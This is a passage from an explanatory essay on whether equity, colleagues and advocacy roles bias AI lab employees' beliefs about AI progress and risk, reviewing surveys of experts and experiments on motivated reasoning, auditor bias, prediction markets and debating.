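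One of the report's authors replied that the question was which scenario would match reality best, so the slow one also covers anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Another reader found that hard to believe, since the scenario includes AI that can do any well-defined hour of a human assistant's work. People who disagree this much about what AI can do today will disagree about 2030 even if they expect the same rate of progress.

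The post also criticises the institute for presenting the answers as probabilities, when LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and someone who thinks this only slightly more likely than not should both answer 30%. The post gives the example of asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. A person who thinks there is a 51% chance of an eruption should answer about 100%, because by then almost every volcanologist will agree on whether it happened. The institute accepted this criticism and now reports that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario.

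These flaws affect every group, so they don't show that one group's answers are worse than another's. But they could make a real difference between groups look smaller. For example, a lab employee who is 90% confident of rapid progress might answer that 40% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, because she expects many of them to deny rapid progress when it comes. A professor who gives rapid progress a 10% chance might answer 15%, because he expects some enthusiasts to choose that scenario whatever happens. Their answers would differ by 25 points even though their beliefs differ by 80. Karger and colleagues also asked participants to predict a panel's judgment, so the same could have happened in their survey.

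The scenarios at either end of the range could also hide differences between respondents. For example, an employee who expects AI far beyond human ability in 2028 and one who expects AI to only just meet the description in 2030 would both choose the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views in the industry.

But the criticism applies to only part of the evidence. Most of LEAP's questions are about outcomes anyone can check, such as the share of taxi rides in self-driving cars, and the institute found few differences between professions on those too.

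Changes in wording have had much larger effects in other surveys. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. When the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the median date was 69 years later, according to the forum post. LEAP's author replied that the two questions may not mean the same thing. Either way, a lab employee answering one question and a professor answering the other could give dates decades apart even if they agreed about everything.

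### Why the studies give different answers

The public hears mostly from lab leaders. In January 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, was nearly certain that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Amodei also said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while LEAP's median expert expected white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% by 2030.

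These leaders expect much faster change than the median expert, but they are not a representative sample of lab employees. They have larger stakes than almost anyone who works for them, and they make their forecasts in public while raising money. They also disagree with each other. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected something one could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, possibly towards the lower end. His range begins in 2030, several years after Amodei's.

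The "industry" group also includes many people who don't work at a frontier lab. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. If those 20 gave an event a 40% chance on average and the other 56 gave it 20%, like the rest of the panel, the industry average would be about 25%. A 20-point gap between frontier lab employees and everyone else would then appear as a five-point gap between industry and the rest of the panel, which a survey of this size could easily miss.

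Karger and colleagues drew on an even wider pool. They sent 454 invitations to people at companies that make leading models and 1,755 to people at the best-funded private AI companies, whether or not those companies train frontier models. Some people were on both lists. Thirty industry professionals completed the survey, roughly one for every 70 invitations.

With so few replies, the people who took part may be unusual. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. That is unlikely to tempt an engineer who is busy with a launch and holds millions of dollars in shares, so the survey probably attracted people who enjoy careful forecasting or are interested in economics. They may be more cautious than their colleagues. The interviews took an hour at most and recruited people who had thought about intelligence explosions, who may be less cautious than their colleagues. Karger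 and colleagues adjusted the economists' results to make them more representative but did not adjust those of the smaller groups, which they warn describe only the people who answered.

The studies also asked about different things. A lab researcher and a professor could give the same forecast for economic growth in 2030 and disagree about whether AI will soon improve itself without human help. Tom Cunningham, the economist who moved from OpenAI to METR, argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in forecasts by source. For growth in 2030, disagreement among economists about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3% of the variation. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario accounted for 16%, and most of the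 rest was each person's own uncertainty. The results for the AI industry and policy staff were similar.

Karger and colleagues concede that two people who choose the same scenario may imagine different levels of ability, so the 0.3% may be too low. A forecast of economic growth is also very weak evidence of a person's AI timelines, because someone who expects AI to surpass people within five years may expect companies to take decades to use it well. A survey of economic forecasts could therefore miss a large difference in timelines between labs and universities.

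The different findings can all be true. Lab leaders make bold forecasts in public, and frontier researchers who think about self-improving AI seem to find it more plausible than academics do. When surveys average a few of those researchers with the rest of the industry, most of the difference disappears. Nobody knows how much ordinary lab engineers and ordinary university researchers would differ if asked the same questions.

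### Differences over strategy

Field and colleagues asked their participants about red lines, which are limits on AI that, if crossed, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One proposal was a treaty against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Participants were divided over red lines, but sceptics inside and outside the labs raised similar objections. If working at a lab makes people oppose rules that would slow their employer, lab researchers should have been more hostile to them than others.

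One lab researcher thought that checking whether everyone obeyed red lines would be a nightmare. Another feared that a threshold that sounds alarming now might turn out to be harmless, and a ban would then prevent useful progress. Two non-profit researchers also had reservations, though a critic of the labs could see self-interest in the lab researchers' remarks. One of the two, who works on forecasting, pointed out that the more precisely someone defines a red line, the less it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. The other preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to firm limits. A former lab researcher compared red lines to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

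Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Support may have been this broad partly because transparency burdens a lab less than a limit on what it can build. It is therefore weak evidence that lab employees and outsiders would agree on more burdensome measures.

Karger and colleagues asked about six policies, including retraining for displaced workers and a universal basic income. One that would affect AI companies directly was a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, with the revenue going to the public. Among the AI industry and policy staff, 42% supported it, compared with 31% of the economists. That 42% is 22 people, who could all be among the group's 25 policy specialists, so the result doesn't show whether people in the industry are willing to accept costs.

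Neither study lets us compare one lab's employees with another's, because Field and colleagues kept their participants' employers anonymous and the surveys pool many companies. On the first day of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, a larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google. This is the closest thing we have to a comparison, but the gap may not reflect a difference in views. If views on strategy do differ between labs, an average across all lab employees would describe no single lab well, and critics would have to say which lab they think has biased its staff.

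## Whether money changes what people sincerely believe

The evidence that money can change sincere belief comes from experiments with small sums and from professions such as auditing, mortgage finance and drug research. Some of it covers only what people say or publish. Nobody has tested AI researchers by randomly giving some of them shares in a frontier lab and comparing their opinions with those of the rest.

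### The price of a comfortable belief

Economists often model motivated belief as a trade-off. A person who believes something more pleasant than the evidence supports gains comfort but makes worse decisions. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, use a simple version that draws on earlier models by Bénabou and Tirole and by Brunnermeier and Parker. If *d* is the distance between what a person believes and what her evidence supports, her net gain from the distortion is roughly

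*Cd* − ½*Md*² − *λd*²

Here *C* is the comfort she gets from moving her belief, *M* is how much she has riding on being right, and *λ* is how hard she finds it to fool herself, which rises as the evidence becomes clearer. Her net gain is largest when

*d* = *C* / (*M* + 2*λ*)

Both penalties grow with the square of the distance from the evidence, so they are almost zero for a very small departure. In this model, anyone who would find a belief comforting leans towards it at least a little.

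Suppose an engineer's evidence supports a 20% chance that her company's models will cause a disaster. If *C* is 1, *M* is 10 and *λ* is 5, the distortion is 0.05, and she believes the chance is 15%. If she has no stake in being right, *M* is zero, the distortion doubles to 0.1, and she believes the chance is 10%.

For a belief like this, *M* is close to zero. A disaster would hurt her as much as anyone, and foreseeing it would spare her only if it led her to do something that prevented it. If her doubts had a one in 100,000 chance of changing what the company does, only a hundred-thousandth of the harm would be attributable to her mistake. But she gets all of the comfort, because she can enjoy her work and her shares without worrying.

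Her beliefs about her own code are different, since a mistake there can ruin a training run the next day. Her beliefs about the share price are different too, since if she is too optimistic, she will keep shares she should have sold and bear the whole loss herself. The model therefore predicts that money will distort an employee's view of whether her company makes the world safer more than her view of what its latest AI system can do.

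Engelmann and colleagues cite research in which people deceived themselves for reasons other than comfort, such as to protect their moral self-image or to become more persuasive. An employee who has to recruit engineers or reassure customers will do it better if she believes what she tells them.

### Testing the trade-off with shocks and losses

In the first of their five experiments, Engelmann and colleagues showed 60 people in Amsterdam a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and asked whether it tilted left or right. In each trial, a tilt in one of the two directions brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Participants could not avoid the shock by giving a different answer, and they could earn money by being accurate, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

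Participants still recognised the dangerous patterns about four percentage points less often than the safe ones. The researchers kept changing which direction was dangerous, so a habit of answering "right" could not explain the gap. Participants also rated their confidence under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, and these ratings showed a bias of similar size. This is good evidence that their beliefs changed, because they had nothing to gain by misreporting them.

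Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. Across all four experiments, the 1,114 participants were right about 78% of the safe patterns and 70% of the dangerous ones. The gap ranged from four percentage points to about 17, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that the results probably vary too much to predict the size of the effect in any particular real setting.

The bias grew when the patterns were harder to read, as the model predicts. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. But the prediction about *M* failed. In the second experiment, raising the payment for a correct answer from 10 pence to £8 left the bias at about 17 points. Participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, so they had noticed the money. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made them more anxious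 but had no statistically significant effect on their bias.

In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Paying more for a correct answer did reduce bias among those who sometimes counted the dots. The few who always counted showed little bias and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh the downsides of fooling themselves. Self-deception seems closer to an automatic process, which clear evidence can limit, and paying for accuracy works only if it leads people to gather better evidence.

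On this account, results that can be counted, such as how many of a hundred programming tasks a model completes, protect a lab employee from wishful thinking. Nobody can count the catastrophes her company has prevented, so even an employee who cares a great deal about accuracy may remain biased on that question.

Wishful thinking disappeared under some conditions in the fifth experiment. Half of its 600 participants began with £16 and lost 50 pence each time a bad pattern appeared. The rest began with nothing and gained 50 pence each time a good pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. The group facing losses showed a wishful bias of about 14 points, while the group that stood to gain was pessimistic by about five points. Some of the second group may have been hedging, since correctly reporting a bad pattern at least gave them a chance of the accuracy payment. Earlier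 experiments, which mostly used gains, had mixed results. One researcher found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and another's apparent success did not replicate.

Employees can see their shares as a possible gain or a possible loss. An engineer who joined last month may see her unvested shares as money she might one day receive, while a colleague who has checked his $20 million holding every morning for weeks may see anything less than that as a loss. If the experiments are a guide, the colleague is more likely to deceive himself.

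Fear of AI could have the same effect on people who own no shares. If anxiety drives wishful thinking, anyone frightened by the idea of an AI catastrophe has a motive to believe that it is unlikely or far away. That includes professors, journalists and civil servants, so an outsider's lower estimate of the risk isn't necessarily less biased than a lab employee's.

### Reading the same file from opposite sides

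An employee also represents a side, and experiments on legal disputes suggest that doing so can affect how people read evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they were reading the same pages. Each predicted how much a real judge had awarded after the judge read the same material, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement.

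Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others learned it afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides in advance failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the other pairs. They also disagreed more about what the judge had decided. The decision was already fixed, and the researchers paid a bonus for predicting it accurately, so participants had no reason to exaggerate. Those who knew their side in advance seem to have noticed and remembered the testimony that helped it.

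In an earlier version with undergraduates and law students, pairs with a larger bias were much more likely to fail to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original. Legal training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned 468 law students to represent one side or the other in a simulated injury case, note that previous research found that both lawyers and law students are prone to such biased judgments when they act for a client.

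A lab engineer who studied the arguments about AI risk before she took the job is like the participants who read the file before they had a side. She sees later evidence, such as internal test results and her managers' explanations of a hurried launch, when she already has a side. If she formed her views on timelines mostly before the job and her views on the company mostly after she started, we should expect her views on the company to be more biased.

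Auditors have a clearer conflict of interest, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The company's auditors also valued its figures slightly more favourably, but chance could explain that difference.

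A line about who had hired the auditors changed their answers, even though the cases were hypothetical and no money depended on the answers. The auditors also had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. But the experiment can't separate what they sincerely thought from what they considered appropriate for an auditor in that role.

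Two further experiments dealt with this problem, using members of the public instead of auditors. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that a panel of accounting and finance professors had settled on.

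Even in private, the sellers' agents in the first of these experiments valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. They had just been paid to take a side, and they couldn't stop favoring that side even when it cost them money. They knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

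How the agents were paid did not reliably change their private valuations. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped their client would award them future business worth up to $10. Agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by it. In the other experiment, every agent received a fixed fee and the gap was still about $5 million. Valuations did not differ significantly between agents who chatted with their clients beforehand and agents who never met them.

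These experiments show changed belief, but they fit poorly with the view that equity is what biases lab employees, since agents with no financial stake in the outcome also leaned towards their clients. If the same is true at a lab, an engineer on a flat salary might still interpret evidence as a representative of her company would. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money, because only about 19 agents worked under each kind of payment and the sums were tiny.

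Threats and rewards may do little to correct the agents' bias, because the agents misjudged it. Fear of prison will keep an auditor from deliberate fraud, but it can't make him correct an error he doesn't know he is making. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction".

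### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bankers bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later assumed that these bankers had known the housing market would crash and had kept quiet because they were paid to. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at how the bankers bought and sold their own homes. Someone who expects a crash should sell their house, or at least avoid buying another, whatever they tell clients.

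"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property dealings of 400 managers who traded or issued mortgage-backed securities, drawn from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in 2006. It compared them with 400 analysts who covered the shares of companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, which helps rule out larger bonuses as the only reason the managers bought houses.

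The managers showed no sign of having foreseen the crash. In 2005, near the top of the market, they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with seven for the analysts and eight for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for how many already owned several homes, the difference from the analysts remained statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers did not. The managers also sold fewer homes than either group that year, and their housing investments did significantly worse over the decade.

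The difference from the analysts was larger in Southern California, where the boom and crash were more extreme, than around New York, although the Californian comparison included only 52 people. Managers at firms whose own shares did badly in the crisis also did particularly badly with their houses. If these people had been selling securities they secretly thought worthless, we would expect the opposite.

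This is strong evidence that the managers sincerely believed what their business depended on, but much weaker evidence that money made them believe it. People optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take jobs in mortgage finance, or the managers may have persuaded each other. Cheng and colleagues also leave open that someone who reasoned well from all the managers' information would have missed the bubble. They could not see whether the managers had bet against housing in some other way, though they point out that such bets were hard to make, and few of the managers would have had the kind of risky loan that failed first.

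Cheng and colleagues looked at managers' houses rather than their shares in their own firms because employees may hold their employer's shares out of loyalty. Similarly, an Anthropic engineer who refuses to sell her shares may be loyal, optimistic or waiting for a better price. Her other long-term decisions would be better evidence of what she believes. If she gives a high chance that AI will replace most human work within five years, but takes out a 30-year mortgage that depends on her salary, she may not hold that forecast very firmly. The mortgage would still be ambiguous evidence if she could pay it off by selling shares.

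### Unpublished trials and insincere recommendations

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their products, and those trials tend to favour the products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared studies with different sources of funding. Studies funded by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-funded studies would.

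Poor methods don't seem to explain this. Company-funded studies were about as good as the others on most standard checks, and better at concealing from participants and staff who was receiving which treatment. Differences between the drugs don't seem to explain it either, as they might if companies paid for trials mainly when they had a promising product. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials of the same drugs against the same alternatives and found that a drug still looked substantially more effective when its maker was the sponsor.

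The main cause seems to be selective reporting. According to ScienceBlog, Oostrom found that manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when their drug did well, and that this could explain most of the sponsorship effect. She suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers declare a trial before they know its result, may overcome the bias. A company that publishes selectively can produce a misleading literature even if every scientist it employs believes what the data show.

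Some of the effect of funding may come from changes in what researchers believe. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies than in other studies. When a researcher describes a modest result as a success, we can't tell from the published papers whether she has come to see it that way or is writing what the sponsor wants to read.

In AI, selective reporting would mostly mislead outsiders. If a lab publishes only the tests on which its model did well, its employees, who have also seen the failures, should be less impressed than the public. Selective reporting could still bias staff at a large company if teams announce their successes to everyone but discuss their failures only among themselves.

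Stock analysts are a clearer case of money changing what people say. They advise investors on which companies' shares to buy, while the banks they work for often hope to earn fees from those companies. In 2002, New York's attorney general published emails in which analysts at Merrill Lynch disparaged internet companies whose shares they were recommending to the public. The conflict of interest had changed what these analysts said without making them believe it.

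Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, looked for insincere optimism without needing private emails. A sincere optimist should recommend a company's shares and also forecast high earnings. An analyst who wants to please the company may recommend its shares but forecast modest earnings, which the company can then beat. This second combination was common in their data, and it was related to how badly an analyst's incentives conflicted with investors' interests. The same approach could work for AI executives. If an executive forecasts transformative AI within two years in interviews but plans hiring and office leases as though it were ten years away, the public forecast is probably marketing.

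### What a money bias would look like at a lab

If equity biases lab employees, it should make them expect progress that raises the share price. It should lead them to overestimate how soon AI products will become reliable, how much customers will pay for them and how well their own company will do against its rivals. It is less clear that equity would bias them toward the shortest timelines. If AI replaced most human work within three years, the shares might be worth a fortune, but a government might instead take over the labs, or money might no longer matter much, so a shareholder has more reason to hope for a decade of rapidly growing sales.

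Equity should also lead employees to underestimate danger, especially any danger that would justify stopping their company's work, and to think too highly of their own employer. This last prediction is the most specific, because a high opinion of OpenAI would not raise the value of an Anthropic employee's shares.

Employees' statements about the speed of progress give the money hypothesis little support. Leo Gao thinks the typical lab employee expects too little progress. Surveys have found that people in the AI industry give roughly the same chance of rapid progress as economists do, although few of the industry respondents worked at frontier labs. The bolder public forecasts of lab leaders may resemble the Merrill Lynch analysts' recommendations.

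Statements about danger are even harder to explain by money. Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. In Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was between 5% and 10%, depending on the question's wording. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he described even graver fears among the people building AI. Someone whose shares determined their beliefs would probably not reach these conclusions.

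Money may still have had an effect. A lab employee who gives a 25% chance of disaster might have said 40% if she had stayed at a university. Frontier labs have attracted many people who were already worried about AI, so their employees could still seem worried even if money had considerably reduced their concern.

A worried employee can also keep her job comfortably without changing her estimate of the danger. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. If she believes that her company increases the chance, she has a strong reason to resign and give up her unvested shares. If she believes that it lowers the chance from 20% to 19%, she can stay and feel that her work may be among the most valuable in the world. No one can measure a one-point reduction, so she will never see evidence that clearly refutes her belief. The experiments on ambiguity suggest that bias should be greatest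 in such cases. A high estimate of the danger even makes the belief more attractive, because it makes the company's supposed contribution more important.

Employees tend to trust their own lab more than its rivals. Of their beliefs, this one best fits a financial motive, but we would expect to find it even if nobody at the lab owned shares. People who already trust a lab are more likely to join it, and agents in experiments favoured their clients even when they were paid a fixed fee.

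The bias could be larger at a lab than in these experiments, which lasted about an hour, because an employee may have the same financial interest and the same employer for five years. But it could also be smaller, because an engineer finds out in her daily work when she has overrated a model, while participants who watched the striped patterns never learned which of their answers were wrong.

An AI engineer can also affect the outcome. Nobody in the experiments could prevent a shock by working harder, but a confident engineering team may succeed partly because it is confident, so some of its optimism about its own product could be justified. Unlike an AI engineer, auditors have a legal duty to be independent, which gives them a standard to check themselves against. The engineer's job is to make the product work, not to value the company impartially.

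The largest difference between the experiment and the labs is the amount of money at stake. Engelmann and colleagues found that a £5 loss biased people about as much as a 10 pence loss did, but they never put more than £25 at risk in any one part of the experiment, so their result doesn't show whether the same is true of a life-changing fortune. If it is, a professor with a modest grant at stake could be as biased as an engineer with $20 million in shares, and the size of lab employees' holdings would be a poor reason to distrust their views.

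Anthropic's listing offers a way to test whether money changes employees' beliefs. Two engineers there may do the same work but have very different holdings because one joined a year earlier. Comparing their opinions today wouldn't isolate the effect of money, because people who joined early may also have been more enthusiastic from the start. But the share price rose by about half within weeks of the November offering, which added far more value to the larger holdings, while both engineers saw the same models and talked to the same colleagues. If Anthropic, or a researcher its employees trusted, had asked them about risk and the company before and after the listing, a greater change among those with more shares would be hard to explain by anything except the money.

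## Whether immersion among colleagues changes belief

Google employees' forecasts moved with the company's share price, according to records from prediction markets it ran from April 2005. Staff bet play money on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) compared the bets with the daily share price, how long employees had worked at Google and where they sat. Google was then a fast-growing company full of engineers, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for a frontier lab, but its employees were betting on products rather than on the arrival of AGI.

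### Bets on the company's goals

Each market covered a question with two to five possible answers. For each answer, traders could buy a security that paid one "Gooble", the play currency, if the answer was right. Someone who thought a launch had a 60% chance of being on time would expect to profit by buying "yes" at 0.45 Goobles, and her purchase would tend to raise the price. The price therefore served as the traders' combined estimate of the probability. Every quarter Google turned the Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. By September 2007, 1,463 people had made 70,706 trades in 270 markets.

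Cowgill and colleagues measured optimism in the 157 markets where they could rank the possible answers by how good they would be for Google, from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best. Prices overstated the likelihood of the best outcomes by about 10 percentage points more than that of neutral ones. Bad luck probably doesn't explain this, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

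In two-outcome markets, the better outcome for Google traded at an average of 46% but happened about 20% of the time, counting each trade equally. But there were only 50 such markets, and two of the paper's calculations give very different margins of error for the gap.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that the optimism came mainly from bets on whether projects would finish on schedule, where employees overpriced the good outcome by about 24 points. They showed no statistically significant optimism about product quality or the number of users. They were too pessimistic, by about 11 points, about outside events such as what a competitor would release.

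Engineers know more about their own projects than about almost anything else they might bet on, so familiarity alone did not protect them from bias. Some may have bet insincerely, since prices appeared on the home page of Google's internal website and a team could make its project look healthy by betting on it. People with friends on a project's team bet more optimistically than others. Team members seem to have done so too, though that result could be due to chance.

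At a third firm, which makes basic materials, employees bet on outside events such as commodity prices and showed almost no optimism. The firm had picked its 57 traders for their expertise, which may also help explain the result. If lab employees resemble Google's, they should be more optimistic about when their own company will finish its next model than about what the whole industry will achieve.

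### Share prices, newcomers and practice

Google employees became more optimistic when the company's shares rose. A 2% rise, roughly one standard deviation of the daily change, increased the optimistic bias by about 4.4 points the next day in the first analysis and by 3 to 4 points in the later one. The effect was gone a day later. If good news about Google had raised both the share price and the forecasts, the forecasts should have stayed high. An effect of greater wealth would also have lasted longer, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the pattern to swings in mood across the company.

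*Mood Swings at Work*, which Zitzewitz still lists as a working paper, reports daily links between a company's share price and its employees' job satisfaction, hours worked and hiring decisions. A researcher who surveyed Anthropic's staff just after a jump in the share price might therefore measure a temporary good mood. She would learn more about the lasting effect of wealth by repeating the survey once the price had been steady for a while.

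Google's newest employees were the most optimistic, which is the opposite of what we would expect if immersion made people optimistic. The difference was small. On the scale from −1 to +1, traders' average position was about 0.07 more optimistic for each year later they had joined. Most recruits came straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may not have realised that deadlines were goals rather than forecasts. Google advised its teams to set targets that they would meet about 65% of the time, so a newcomer who took every target as a prediction would have been far too optimistic.

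Leo Gao describes most people at OpenAI as fairly new, so its workforce could make this mistake. But newcomers may also be optimistic already when they join, and Google's data don't show what the recruits believed beforehand.

The optimistic bias shrank from about 21 points at the start of the study to roughly zero by the end. Traders who had done badly were less likely to take part in the next quarter, and those with good records tended to bet against optimistic prices. Making more trades did not by itself significantly reduce a person's optimism, so poor forecasters dropping out may explain much of the improvement.

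The employees' combined forecasts were useful despite biases such as a lean towards good news. On questions about demand for Google's products, the market's average squared error was 27% lower than that of forecasts derived from the ranges in-house experts chose when setting up the questions. The traders learned every quarter whether they had been right, while lab employees rarely find out whether they were right about strategy.

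### Who sat next to whom

Cowgill and colleagues knew exactly where desks were on four of Google's American campuses. An employee was 12% to 20% more likely to take one side of a trade if a colleague ten feet away had bet the same way. The effect weakened with distance, and people on different floors of a building were no more alike in their bets than people in different cities. A five-foot partition between two desks made no difference.

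Google employees changed desks about every 90 days, which let Cowgill and colleagues test whether neighbors bet alike because they influenced each other or because Google had seated like-minded people together. A trader's bets matched those of people who had sat nearby three months earlier, but hardly matched those of people who would sit nearby three months later. This is good evidence that sitting together changed what people thought.

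The seating data is weaker evidence of bias, because it can't show whether one neighbour gave another real information, such as news that a project was behind schedule, or just sounded enthusiastic. Most of the questions were also peripheral to people's jobs, so employees may have picked up opinions in casual conversation that they would have checked if the questions had mattered more. The seating analysis comes from the 2008 draft, and the later paper concentrates on how accurate the markets were.

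Still, although Google's engineers could email anyone in the company, their opinions spread most strongly to people within a few feet of them. This makes it more plausible that social reasons explain why Miles Brundage found it easier to "feel the AGI" inside the industry. Reading test results at home may not have the same effect as sitting beside someone who is amazed by them.

### Arguing for an assigned side

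Some lab employees spend much of their time arguing for the company to recruits, customers and legislators. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested whether arguing for a position makes people believe it. The study surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, which assign speakers at random to defend or oppose a motion. One motion was that the house regretted the European Union's introduction of free movement.

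The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before they spoke, they estimated the probability of factual claims that would help one side, and the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates on it in other rooms. They could win money for accurate answers. Debaters about to defend the motion rated claims that favoured it 7 points more likely to be true than their opponents did, and put its chance of winning elsewhere about 6 points higher. At the start of the tournament, before they knew the motions or their sides, the two groups had given similar answers to factual questions.

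Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly narrow either gap. Afterwards, the gap was about 5 points for factual beliefs and 8 for confidence, and neither change was statistically significant. The debaters could name more arguments for the opposing side than before, so they had listened. On the second day of the online tournaments, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates.

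Over the same hour, however, the gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate kept reinforcing the side people were assigned to defend, but not their politics, which many were arguing against. If this is right, a public debate between a lab's policy chief and a critic will do little to bring their beliefs together, while a private conversation in which neither has to defend a position might do more.

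These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for facts and confidence. Schwardmann and colleagues found no clear effect before the debate on a third measure, donations to charities linked to the motion. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the size found in laboratory studies. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the bias, as in the experiments with striped patterns. Experienced debaters were about half as biased as beginners about facts, but just as biased about how strong their own side's case was. A lab employee's view on strategy, such as whether the company should keep competing to build frontier AI, is closer to that second judgment.

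The effect could be deeper in a lobbyist, who may defend the same company for years, than in a debater, who expects to defend some other position in the next round, but nobody has measured this. An engineer who writes code all day and rarely discusses the company with outsiders should be affected less. A campaigner against the labs also spends her days arguing for one side, and the experiment gives no reason to expect her to resist the effect better than the lobbyist.

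### How denial spreads in Bénabou's model

Colleagues could also affect belief without saying anything persuasive. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models people who share a project and see the same public warning, which each person either accepts or finds a way to discount. The model leaves out private information and any gain from acting like the others. Denial can still spread, because each person's choice affects the outcomes the others have to face.

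In the model, a person's final payoff is

*U* = *θ*[*αe* + (1 − *α*)*ē*]

Here *e* is 1 if she works on the project and 0 if she doesn't, and *ē* is her colleagues' average effort. *θ* is the project's value, which may be negative, and *α* is the share of her payoff that depends on her own work. Before she learns the outcome, she bears the burden of any work she does, and she enjoys hope or suffers dread in proportion to what she expects.

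Suppose Ana and Ben are the only two people on a project and *α* is one half. If the project is sound, *θ* is 10, and each person who works gains 5 from it and brings the other 5. If it is flawed, *θ* is −10, and each person who works makes both lose 5. Working also lowers the worker's own payoff by 1. Hope and dread count for half of the payoff a person expects. Ana and Ben then receive a warning that the project is flawed. Someone who accepts the warning stops working. Someone who denies it keeps working, believing that the project is sound and that both will gain 10 from it.

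If Ben accepts the warning and stops, Ana does best to accept it too, which leaves her with 0. If she denied it, she would gain 5 from hope, lose 1 from working and finally lose 5, for a total of −1.

If Ben carries on, she will lose 5 because of his work even if she stops. If she accepts the warning, she suffers 2.5 of dread and then loses the 5, for a total of −7.5. If she denies it, she enjoys 5 of hope, spends 1 and loses 10, for a total of −6. Denial has become the better choice, although it makes her real losses larger.

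| Ana's total payoff | Ana accepts the warning | Ana denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben accepts it | 0 | −1 |
| Ben denies it | −7.5 | −6 |

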